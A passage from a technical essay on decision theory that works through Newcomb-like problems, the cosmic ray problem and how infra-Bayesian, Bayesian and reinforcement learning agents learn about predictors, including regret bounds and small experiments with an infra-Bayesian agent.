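In Gelb's model, a true forecast is only slightly worse than a false one for an agent that pays. Gelb scales the losses so that winning $10,000 is 0, breaking even is about 0.99 and losing $100 is 1. If the forecast is that the agent would pay, its average loss is 0.5. If the forecast is that it would refuse, heads leads to a contradiction, which counts as a loss of 0, and tails brings no reward, so the average is about 0.495. Paying therefore has a worst-case loss of 0.5, well below the 0.99 for refusing.

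### Predictors that reward refusing

A reader of Nesov's post proposed a rival predictor called No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Another reader concluded that the best policy depends on which predictor the agent expects to meet. If it meets No-mega with probability x and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − x) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000x. Paying is better when x is below about 0.33.

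One reply was that an agent facing Omega has excellent evidence that Omega exists and none that No-mega does, but this is incomplete for an agent that selects its policy in advance. In situations where Omega never appears, No-mega rewards agents whose policy is to refuse Omega, and meeting Omega doesn't remove those situations from the agent's original calculation. If the agent initially overestimated how common No-mega is, it will refuse Omega however clear the evidence for Omega is. Committing to a policy stops it from abandoning a bad plan as well as a good one. The better reply in the discussion was that a reasonable prior should make x small, since a predictor that rewards refusing seems no more likely than one that gives the same reward for paying, and the two cancel out.

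A maximin agent that includes both predictors in its set without assigning them weights has a worst case of 0 whether it pays or refuses, because paying earns nothing from No-mega and refusing earns nothing from Omega.

One reader imagined a version with higher stakes, in which Omega asks for fifteen murders and would have given the secret of safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed the other way. Another objected that anyone who seemed to receive this offer had more likely gone insane. Multiplying the demand and the prize by the same factor doesn't change the break-even probability, but a more extravagant offer is less likely to be genuine. An agent might therefore be right to pay $100 and refuse the larger demand under the same decision theory.

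### A false belief about one's own act

In the cosmic ray problem, the agent is wrong about itself, whereas in each of the problems above it could be wrong about somebody else. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that may take either $1 or $100. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and it then needs a $1,000 medical check-up.

Suppose an evidential agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. It then thinks that if it takes the $100, a ray has probably struck, which would leave it $900 worse off, so it takes the $1. If r is the probability it assigns to a ray given that it takes the $100, the expected value of taking the $100 is 100 − 1,000r dollars. The agent therefore takes the $1 whenever r is above 0.099.

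Experience won't correct this belief. The agent takes the $100 only when a ray strikes, so its record matches the pattern it feared, and it loses $99 whenever no ray strikes. An agent with a mistaken belief about an outside predictor might at least see a forecast fail. A causal or functional agent with the same belief about rays would ignore the correlation, take the $100 and find out that the belief was false.

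Soares and Fallenstein gave an earlier version of this problem, in which an agent would pay to be reset if it found itself taking the best action. They raised it as an objection to a proposed fix for evidential decision theory. The fix makes the agent slightly uncertain about which action it will take, so that it can calculate probabilities conditional on the alternatives. Those probabilities may reflect what could make the agent behave oddly rather than what the action would achieve.

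### Three encodings of one story

Appel worked through the cosmic ray problem for an infra-Bayesian agent in 2021. Going left has utility 0.4 and going right has utility 0.5, but both have utility 0 if a ray has corrupted the agent's decision. The agent starts out nearly certain that it will go left.

To value an act, the agent updates on taking it. Any probability that a distribution gave to the other act is treated as a contradiction and counts as utility 1, the maximum. (When the agent updates on an observation, it instead keeps the actual value of what it has ruled out.) The act's value is the lowest that any distribution in the agent's set gives it. Appel shows that the result depends on how one formalizes the story.

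| Encoding | Distributions in the set | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single distribution | Left 0.999, right with a ray 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Going right brings the ray | (a) Left for certain; (b) right with a ray for certain | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Rays are rare either way | (a) Left 0.999, right with a ray 0.001; (b) right 0.999, left with a ray 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

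In the single-distribution encoding, left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006, and right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The agent goes right because it was almost certain it wouldn't. The calculation leaves out the 0.5 for going right without a ray, because the distribution doesn't contain that case. Appel notes that by the same reasoning an agent might launch nuclear weapons because it had been confident it wouldn't.

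Some other decision theories include a milder rule of this kind. In modal decision theory, an agent takes any action it proves it won't take, which prevents self-fulfilling beliefs about its own behaviour. The infra-Bayesian version applies much more widely. If the agent gives probability q to going left and the rest to going right with a ray, left is worth 1 − 0.6q and right is worth q. It therefore goes right if q is above 0.625 and left if q is below. Any confident belief about what it will do makes it do the opposite, and its belief can match its behaviour only at q = 0.625, where it is indifferent between the two.

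The encodings with two distributions avoid this, because each act has a distribution in which the agent probably takes it. If going right brings the ray, right has a value of 0 in the distribution where the agent probably goes right, and the contradiction in the other distribution cannot raise the minimum. If rays are rare either way, the values are 0.4006 for left and 0.5005 for right. The agent therefore goes left in the first case and right in the second, which is correct for the situation each encoding describes.

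### Is it a fault that the encoding matters?

Appel concludes that one should leave the agent with Knightian uncertainty about its own act rather than force the decision problem into a single distribution. The reason is that an agent can look at what its beliefs predict and then think further before it acts. Its own decision is therefore like the move of an opponent with more computing power, which is the kind of uncertainty the Knightian approach is meant to handle.

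The difference between the two-distribution encodings counts in the formalism's favour. If an agent goes right only when a ray strikes, going right might attract rays, or the pattern might be an accident of the agent's habits, and the agent should act differently in each case. An evidential agent cannot tell the two cases apart if both give the same probabilities, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has to be told which is true. Functional decision theory similarly requires a graph showing what depends on the agent's decisions, and Yudkowsky and Soares call how to infer that graph perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

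The single-distribution encoding is a weakness. A Bayesian would naturally write down a belief in this form, and the mathematics does not rule it out. In Aryal and colleagues' terms, it is a classical mixture of "left" and "right with a ray". A Knightian mixture of the same two components gives the encoding in which going right brings the ray. A designer who picks the wrong kind of mixture therefore reverses the agent's choice. If going right does bring the ray, the agent with the single distribution gets 0 when 0.4 was available, while an evidential agent with the same distribution goes left and gets 0.4.

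The blackmail problem has the same weak point. Gelb's model gives the right answer because it includes an environment for each forecast. Suppose a designer was so sure the agent would refuse that they left out the environment in which it is forecast to pay. In the remaining environment, refusing has a loss of 0.01. Paying contradicts the forecast whenever the letter comes, so it has a loss of 0, and the agent pays.

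Even with one distribution for each act, the encoding works only if contradictions have a finite reward. If the reward is infinite and rays are rare under both distributions, each distribution still gives some probability to each act, so both acts have infinite value and the agent has no basis for choosing.

An agent that is unsure which encoding is right can treat them as hypotheses and weight them. If rays are rare, going left does worse than going right by about 0.1. If going right brings the ray, going right does worse by 0.4. The agent therefore goes right if its weight on "going right brings the ray" is below about 0.2. Weighting helps less if one of the hypotheses is the single distribution, which favours going right by almost 0.6. If the single distribution has a weight above about 0.4, the agent goes right even when all the remaining weight is on "going right brings the ray".

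## Learning about a predictor over repeated encounters

In the cosmic ray problem, experience never corrects the agent's mistake. An agent that keeps meeting the same predictor has a better chance of correcting its mistake, because it sees in every round whether the forecast matched its act. If the predictor's accuracy is constant and is among the agent's hypotheses, a Bayesian estimate converges on it. Learning is harder when every hypothesis is false, or when the agent's own behaviour determines what it observes.

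### When no hypothesis is true

Suppose a predictor's true accuracy is 0.7, but the agent considers only two accuracies, 0.5 and 0.9, and thinks them equally likely. Its mean estimate is also 0.7, so it one-boxes and earns 7 a round on average, whereas two-boxing would earn 4.

As the agent learns, each correct forecast multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. When seven forecasts in ten are correct, the logarithm of the odds falls by about 0.07 a round. After about 27 rounds at that rate, the odds are below 1 to 7, the mean estimate is below 0.55, and the agent takes both boxes. From then on it loses 3 a round, and more data only makes it more confident in 0.5.

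This is how a Bayesian posterior normally behaves when no hypothesis is true and the observations come from a fixed distribution. It settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true accuracy α and a hypothesis h, the divergence is

α ln(α/h) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − h)).

With α = 0.7, this is 0.082 for the hypothesis 0.5 and 0.154 for the hypothesis 0.9. The measure is large when a hypothesis gave a low probability to something that often happens, and it does not depend on payoffs. An agent that acts on the closest hypothesis can therefore choose the worse act. With these two hypotheses, that happens whenever the true accuracy is between 0.55 and about 0.73.

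Adding more accuracies to the list cures this example. It doesn't help if the predictor has no fixed accuracy.

### A predictor that copies the last act

The agent now considers every accuracy from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior. After n rounds, its mean estimate is (correct forecasts + 1)/(n + 2). The predictor, however, forecasts two-boxing before the first round and after that forecasts that the agent will repeat its last act.

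| Round | Estimated accuracy | Agent takes | Forecast | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Both boxes | Both boxes | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | One box | Both boxes | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Both boxes | One box | 11 |
| 4 | 0.40 | Both boxes | Both boxes | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | Both boxes | Both boxes | 1 |
| 6 | 0.57 | One box | Both boxes | 0 |
| 7 | 0.50 | Both boxes | One box | 11 |

The pattern repeats forever. Whenever the estimate rises above 0.55, the agent one-boxes and finds an empty box, which pushes the estimate back below 0.55. The agent then takes both boxes and finds the opaque one full, so the forecast is wrong again. After that, it keeps two-boxing, and the forecasts are correct, until the estimate rises above 0.55 again.

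In the long run the estimate settles at 0.55, the actual share of forecasts that come true. At that accuracy the agent expects 5.5 from either act, but it averages about 3.0 because it one-boxes only when the box is empty. If it always one-boxed, it would get 10 in every round after the first.

The agent is right about how often the forecasts are correct, but it misjudges how its acts affect later forecasts because none of its hypotheses includes such an effect. It also has no reason to experiment, since under every hypothesis it would learn equally much about the forecasts' accuracy from either act. An agent that included the copying rule among its hypotheses and planned ahead would work out that by taking both boxes it would gain 1 now and lose 10 in the next round.

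### Agents that learn the value of each act

Many reinforcement learning agents keep a running estimate of the reward each act brings and mostly choose the act with the highest estimate, without using explicit hypotheses. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how such agents behave when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its act.

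Their main theorem assumes that the agent chooses the act with the highest estimated value more and more reliably, and that if its policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Under these assumptions, if the policy converges, every act the agent still takes must be optimal *given that policy*. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the agent's one-boxing rate p. One-boxing is worth 10p on average and two-boxing 10p + 5. Two-boxing is better whatever p is, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5, whereas always one-boxing would earn 10. With 1 in the transparent box instead of 5, the learner can converge only to a policy that earns 1.

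Suppose the learner currently one-boxes 99% of the time, so the opaque box is nearly always full. When it does take both boxes, it usually gets 11. Its estimate for two-boxing rises above its estimate for one-boxing, and it shifts towards two-boxing. The box is then full less often and both estimates fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays higher, so the shift continues.

Sometimes the policy cannot converge. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the agent's policy assigns to that city. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. Tossing a fair coin is both the best policy, with an expected payoff of 5, and the only ratifiable one. But a learner that chooses its current favourite act, except when it occasionally explores, never mixes evenly, so its favourite keeps changing.

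Learners whose action probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated them in a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which gives an average reward of about 6.7. The learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

Whether these failures occur depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, the average reward of each act does not depend on the agent's policy, so an ordinary learner discovers the better act by trying both. Bell and colleagues note that this version, the usual one, needs no special theory. Kosoy likewise says that classical reinforcement learning succeeds in the original Newcomb's problem when the agent plays it repeatedly, but fails in arbitrary variants.

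A learner can also solve this problem by estimating the value of whole policies instead of acts. Against the predictor that matches the policy's odds, it would try one-boxing for a while, then two-boxing, and find that their payoffs average 10 and 1. Kosoy accepts that this works but calls it blind trial and error. If the agent sees one of ten signals before each choice, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies to try. An agent that can learn "the forecast is usually right, whatever the signal" doesn't need to try each one separately.

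### What an infra-Bayesian learner can count on

An infra-Bayesian learner starts with a class of partial hypotheses. Let E_Θ(π) be the lower expectation of policy π's reward under the hypothesis Θ, discounted by γ as before. The regret of π under Θ is

R(π, Θ) = max over π′ of E_Θ(π′) − E_Θ(π).

The class is *learnable* if there is a policy for each γ such that, for every Θ in the class, this regret goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. A patient enough agent then does nearly as well in the worst case as if it knew which hypothesis to use.

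In the long run, the agent therefore earns at least the value guaranteed by *every* true hypothesis in its class, even if none of them fully describes the environment.

The hypothesis "the accuracy is at least 0.8" allows the accuracy to change from round to round, by any rule and in response to anything that has happened. Under this hypothesis, one-boxing still earns at least 8 a round on average, while two-boxing could earn as little as 1. An agent that learns a class containing this hypothesis will average at least 8 a round in the long run if the hypothesis is true. If the class also contains "the accuracy is at least 0.9" and that is true, the agent will average at least 9.

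A simple rule is enough to learn such hypotheses when the predictor foresees the act. The agent chooses whichever act has the better average payoff so far and tries the other less and less often. If the predictor's accuracy is at least 0.8, the average payoff for one-boxing can't stay below 8. The agent could settle on two-boxing only if its average were at least as high, so the agent averages at least 8 in the long run either way.

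The guarantee can be much less than the best available reward. Suppose the predictor's accuracy alternates between 0.5 and 1, and the only true hypothesis in the class is that it is at least 0.5. An agent that knew the pattern would take both boxes in the coin-flip rounds and one box in the others, averaging (6 + 10)/2 = 8. For an agent that cannot randomize, the hypothesis guarantees only 5. An agent that always one-boxes averages 7.5, so it has no regret by the infra-Bayesian measure and a regret of 0.5 by the ordinary one.

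Partial hypotheses also help with the predictor that copies the last act. The agent needs only the hypothesis "if I one-boxed in the last round, the box is full". It doesn't specify what happens after two-boxing, but it guarantees 10 a round from the second round on if the agent keeps one-boxing. Kosoy proved that a class of such hypotheses is learnable if each has finitely many hidden states and the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. Here the two states are "one-boxed last time" and "two-boxed last time", and the agent can move between them at will.

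A Bayesian could also learn to one-box here, but its hypothesis would have to fill in the missing half, and if it filled that half in wrongly, the usual theorems would no longer apply. Kosoy claims more broadly that an infra-Bayesian learner provably approaches the optimal reward in any repeated Newcomb-like problem that satisfies pseudocausality, but adds that this describes what a good agent should achieve and is not yet an algorithm.

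### How fast can it learn?

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an algorithm and a rate for some of these problems. In each round the agent picks an arm, meaning one of the available options. Each arm has a fixed credal set of outcome distributions, and the agent does not know these sets. Nature can then pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, based on the arm and everything that has happened so far. An arm could be an act or a whole policy, such as one-boxing with a given probability.

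The regret over N rounds is N times the best guaranteed value of any arm, minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst case. Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of plausible hypotheses. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the best arm for it until the average outcome rules out much of the set, then repeats the process. The agent either gets the guaranteed reward or learns that the hypothesis was wrong.

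Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

R × S⁻¹ × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C.

Here D_Z is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space, D_W is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis puts on the outcomes, and C is the range of the rewards. R measures how large the hypotheses' parameters are, and S measures the angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the possible distributions. Since the bound grows with √N, the average regret over N rounds shrinks with 1/√N. If the hypotheses are separated by a positive gap, the total regret grows only with the logarithm of N. Kosoy also proves lower bounds showing that R, S and D_Z have to appear in some form, but leaves open whether D_W does.

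The bound as stated does not cover the hypothesis that the accuracy is at least 0.8, because Kosoy assumes that hypotheses consist of equations, not inequalities. If the agent sees only whether the box is full, an equation can either fix the probability that it is full exactly or leave it completely open. Kosoy makes this assumption partly because simple problems with inequalities often have poor regret bounds. The simple rule above still works with only two acts, so the restriction matters mainly when there are many.

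Extra observations can get around this problem. Suppose the agent learns after each round whether the predictor had studied it carefully. Its hypothesis could then be that the predictor is careful in exactly 80% of rounds and always right when it is careful, with no assumption about the other rounds. Both conditions are equations, and they fit one of Kosoy's worked families of examples. Under this hypothesis, one-boxing is again worth at least 8.

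*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends these results to a much wider range of problems, in which nature may again respond to the past. Its upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine exactly when regret can grow no faster than a power of N with exponent below 1. The paper also improves the known bounds for linear bandits and for reinforcement learning with finitely many states, but does not address how much computation the agent needs.

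*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies computation in this setting and compares the setting with smoothed online learning, where limits on the adversary can make efficient learning possible. A robust bandit agent's task is harder in one respect, because it has to learn the credal set, which the agent in smoothed learning already knows. It is easier in another, because the agent only has to match the worst-case value of the true hypothesis rather than the best hypothesis in hindsight.

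### How much do the guarantees deliver?

All these theorems exclude traps, which are acts with irreversible consequences. Suppose one predictor leaves the opaque box empty forever once the agent has taken both boxes, and another does the same once the agent has taken only one. If the agent takes both boxes in the first round, it can get at most 1 a round from the first predictor from then on, instead of 10. If it takes only one, it can get at most 1 a round from the second, instead of 11. No policy has low regret against both predictors, so a class containing both is not learnable. Traps are as much a problem for classical learning theory as for infra-Bayesianism.

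A critic who wrote a technical account of the theory argues that its guarantees are weak even without traps. In the critic's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Then some good things happen that none of its hypotheses explain, such as finding a coin in its pocket. The agent is now doing better than its guaranteed value, so it could touch the stove without violating the regret bound.

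The same thing can happen with the boxes. Suppose the agent's best true hypothesis is that the predictor's accuracy is at least 0.8, and this hypothesis places no limits on other income. The predictor is in fact perfect, and the agent also receives an unexplained gift of 8 every round. If the agent takes both boxes whenever it receives the gift, it gets 9 a round. This is more than the guaranteed 8, so the policy has no regret under the hypothesis, even though the agent would get 18 a round by taking one box. Murphy would never use the gift to trick the agent into taking both boxes, because the gift is worth more than the 7 by which two-boxing falls short of the guarantee.

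One remedy is to add the hypothesis that other income is at least 8. The guarantee then rises to 16, and two-boxing has a regret of 7. To cover gifts of any size, the agent would need such a hypothesis for many amounts. The critic doubts that this works in general, because other income may be irregular and a hypothesis about its average has to specify a period. For example, a hypothesis might say that every 100 rounds bring at least a certain amount, but if good and bad spells keep getting longer, every hypothesis of this kind eventually fails. An average over the agent's whole life would depend on γ, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow. If it did, a hypothesis could say that the stove turns things to gold once the agent has touched it for half its life, and the agent could test this only by burning itself for that long.

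The critic grants that every agent has to explore, but finds it odd that a change in the weather can remove a guarantee about a stove the agent already understands. Kosoy concedes that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove. But a natural algorithm with a good regret bound picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if doing so was beneficial under some plausible hypothesis. Kosoy looked for a stronger formal requirement that would exclude such behaviour, but the obvious candidate fails because two true hypotheses may have no optimal policy in common. Kosoy tentatively concludes that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, since it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

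This distinction between the theorem and the algorithm is useful, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the theory was meant to replace expectations about sensible algorithms with proofs.

The critic also gives an example where partial knowledge is enough. An agent loses 1 whenever it performs a certain pointless act, and 10 whenever the next bit in a sequence is 1. The bit is 1 exactly when its position is not divisible by any square larger than 1. The agent has no hypothesis that describes this sequence fully, but it has the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0. Under that hypothesis, Murphy could raise the share of 1s from about 0.608 to 0.667, which would add about 0.59 to the agent's loss each round. Tricking the agent into the pointless act would add 1 each round. A policy that could be tricked this way would therefore have regret under the hypothesis,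 so a good learner must avoid it, while a classical learner without the full pattern might not.

Bayesian agents can also do better outside their hypothesis class than the theorems about them guarantee. Kosoy's example of a partial regularity was a string in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the rest are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a Bayesian with a suitable simplicity prior over computable sequences learns to predict those zeros, even if the other bits follow no computable rule. The result covers only prediction, so it doesn't show that a Bayesian would choose well when its acts might affect the sequence.

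### When the agent is stronger than the predictor

The relative computing power of an agent and a predictor also affects what the agent can learn about the predictor. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the agent can work out the forecast before it chooses. If it then picks the best response to that forecast, it takes both boxes every time. Even a weak predictor may be able to foresee this and leave the opaque box empty.

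Kosoy objects to this setup because an agent with far more computing power than the predictor can calculate the forecast and do the opposite, guaranteeing that the forecast is wrong. So one can't assume that the predictor is right from the first round, and the agent would have to learn that it is. Another researcher replied that the agent can make itself unpredictable but has no reason to. Doing the opposite of the forecast yields 11 if the forecast is one-boxing and 0 if it is two-boxing. Against a predictor that makes each forecast half the time, this averages 5.5, whereas a predictable one-boxer could get 10. The researcher suggested that the agent should settle on one-boxing early in its deliberation, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning.

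Kosoy then showed how an agent might learn to do this. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent and succeeds as long as the agent runs no program that requires more computation than the predictor can simulate. If the simulation fails, the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The agent can learn the partial hypothesis "if I avoid those programs and take one box, the box will be full", which guarantees 10. It could also learn exactly how the forecast depends on its own internal state, but that more detailed hypothesis guarantees only 1 because it doesn't specify what state the agent will be in.

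The two researchers also disagreed about impatient agents. Against the predictor that copies the agent's last act, one-boxing is better only if the agent values the next round at more than a tenth of the present one. Kosoy accepted that a more impatient agent should take both boxes. The other researcher answered that a predictor able to study the agent before the first round would reward a one-boxer immediately, so impatience would not justify taking both boxes. Kosoy replied that an agent that starts out ignorant must be patient to have time to learn anything.

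### Keeping the agent Bayesian

An alternative to partial hypotheses is to give the Bayesian agent a hypothesis class large enough to contain a true description of the world, including the agent itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach with an agent whose hypotheses describe whole universes of which it is a part. The agent predicts its own acts along with its observations, and values acts as evidential decision theory recommends. If a predictor resembles the agent, the agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the predictor's forecast.

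The approach needs realizability, which game theorists call a grain of truth. An agent that could compute a perfect model of everything around it would run into the self-reference problem Gelb describes. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including those that consult the device, and randomizes where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth, even when other agents are learning at the same time.

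This solves the realizability problem in principle, but the agents are incomputable and must all use the same oracle. Their predictions about one another are consistent partly because the oracle has fixed them in advance. The solution might not cover a predictor that works in some other way.

Correct predictions about what happens also do not guarantee good choices. An agent may hold a dogmatic belief, one that keeps it from making the observations that would refute it. Suppose it is 99% sure that taking one box even once would leave both boxes empty forever, and gives the remaining 1% to a perfect predictor. For each later round, testing this belief has an expected loss of 0.99 and an expected gain of 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. The agent therefore never runs the test, however many rounds remain, and keeps earning 1 a round when it could earn 10.

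Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some dogmatic belief makes that policy the agent's best response. Self-prediction can worsen this problem, because the agent may treat any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Forced exploration would expose such a belief if it were false, but would be disastrous if it were true. The infra-Bayesian theorems avoid this problem only because they assume there are no traps.

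A practical version of the agent would have to approximate the oracle and would probably lose the grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether its performance would then degrade gracefully. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only a partial true hypothesis, but that hypothesis must guarantee a worthwhile payoff. If the only true hypothesis in its class is that the transparent box holds 1, the agent is guaranteed only 1 per round.

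## Experiments with a working infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. It handles small problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over from one round to the next. *Finding the Frame*, a workshop at RLC 2026 on the conceptual foundations of reinforcement learning, accepted their paper.

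The infra-Bayesian agent faces a predictor in one of the four experiments. In another, it competes with Bayesian agents that have a badly wrong prior. No experiment combines the two, so none tests an infra-Bayesian agent that is wrong about its predictor.

### How the program stores beliefs and chooses

A set of a-measures usually has infinitely many members. The program stores only the corners of the set, as one can describe a polygon by listing its vertices. This is enough because the agent only needs a policy's lowest expected value over the set, which always occurs at a corner. For example, if the predictor's accuracy α lies between 0.5 and 1, the value of each policy changes linearly with α, so the two a-measures at the endpoints give the same lower expectations as the whole range. Updating on an observation turns straight lines into straight lines, so it creates no new corners.

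Each a-measure also contains a probability distribution over complete histories, which the program has to compress. For slot machines that pay either 1 or 0, the order of the payments doesn't matter, so the program records only how many times the agent has pulled each arm and how many times that arm has paid. Suppose an arm pays with probability 0.3 or 0.7, and the agent starts out thinking the two are equally likely. After ten pulls and six payments, the odds in favour of 0.7 are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1.

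In each round, the agent calculates the lower expectation of each policy in a list of candidates, some of which randomize. It picks the best policy and draws an act from it. The environment receives both the policy and the act, and the agent then updates on what it observes. In Newcomb's problem, the set of a-measures depends directly on the policy, as in Appel and Kosoy's belief functions, so the program doesn't need Nirvana.

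### Two experiments with slot machines

The first experiment checks the code. An infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent played four two-armed slot machines, each with a better second arm. Both agents started with the same list of possible payment probabilities and the same uniform prior, which the infra-Bayesian agent held in a single a-measure. The minimum over one a-measure is its value, so the two agents should behave identically. On the same random seeds, they made exactly the same choices and had the same regret. This confirms that the program includes Bayesian learning as a special case, but it doesn't test worst-case choice.

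In the second experiment, the first arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent treats the ranges as Knightian uncertainty. The worst-case probability is 0.3 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, so the agent always pulls the second arm and averages a reward of at least 0.4 per round.

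Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents priors with all the weight on one corner of the allowed region. Only one of the four corners, 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, favours the first arm. A Bayesian with that prior keeps pulling the first arm whatever it observes, and it loses 0.5 a round if the probabilities are really 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent never loses more than 0.3 a round. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm, since it would expect 0.6 from it and 0.5 from the first. The experiment therefore shows that some priors, but not all, lead a Bayesian to choose badly in this problem.

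Always pulling the second arm doesn't minimize the worst-case regret either. An agent that pulled the first arm with probability 3/8 each round would have an expected regret of at most about 0.19 per round, provided the mechanism couldn't predict its random draws.

Aryal and colleagues think their agent would be right not to switch even if the first arm kept giving higher rewards, because an adversary might be making that arm look attractive. Adversarial-bandit algorithms are designed for this situation. Kosoy notes that, for a finite number of arms, their regret against the best fixed arm grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The second arm's average reward is always at least 0.4, so such an algorithm would also average at least 0.4 in the long run, even against an adversary. If the probabilities stayed at 0.7 and 0.4, it would average close to 0.7, while the infra-Bayesian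 agent would stay at 0.4 and lose 3,000 in expected reward over 10,000 rounds.

### Newcomb's problem with a known accuracy

The third experiment uses the two boxes with prizes of 10 and 1. Over 1,000 episodes at each setting, the agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below, and its average reward matched the calculated optimum.

Because the agent knew the payoffs and the exact accuracy, it maximized V(p), as a Bayesian following updateless decision theory would. Aryal and colleagues say that it outperforms classical decision theory agents. It does outperform a causal agent whenever the accuracy is above 0.55, but it earns the same amount as an evidential agent.

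They report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric version and a coordination game. Some of these problems require randomizing, and in those the result depends slightly on the list of candidate policies. For example, if the listed probabilities went up in steps of 0.1, the agent in asymmetric Death in Damascus would go to Aleppo with probability 0.7 instead of two-thirds, and average 6.65 instead of 6.67.

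Aryal and colleagues' agent starts with the predictor's correct accuracy, so they gave it a model of Newcomb's problem that doesn't change with observations. An agent that started with the wrong accuracy would therefore never correct it. If the designer had entered 0.5 and the predictor were perfect, the agent would take both boxes and find the opaque one empty every time. In each of 1,000 episodes, it would get 9 less than if it had taken only the opaque box. A Bayesian agent that initially assigned some probability to higher accuracies would learn from the empty boxes.

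Even an agent that is told the predictor's true accuracy may have to work out whether that figure applies to its own case. Neal analyses a predictor that is right 70% of the time, with participants who know something about themselves that the predictor doesn't. These participants believe the predictor has a 70% chance of being right about them only if their priors meet certain symmetry conditions. The experiment avoids this problem by giving the agent and the simulated predictor the same α.

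### The trap bandit

The fourth experiment does test wrong priors. The agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000.

Both types of Bayesian agent start with a probability that the world is risky. The greedy type always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward, and the other uses Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whether the world is risky instead of assigning it a probability, but it has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives a reward more often. The table shows each agent's total regret over a run.

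| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
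| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. The trap then averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. A regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of the trap, and 609.6 to about 63 pulls. In a safe world, the worse arm averages 0.4 less than the better one, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. The greedy Bayesian with the correct prior typically pulled it only once. Both agents quickly learned which arm gave a reward more often, but the Bayesian then kept pulling that arm, while the infra-Bayesian agent avoided it.

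In risky worlds, the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls the trap until the first catastrophe. It then assigns probability 1 to the world being risky, because a loss of 1,000 is impossible in a safe world. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, close to the 65% in the table. In the remaining runs, no catastrophe occurs and the agent keeps pulling the trap until the end.

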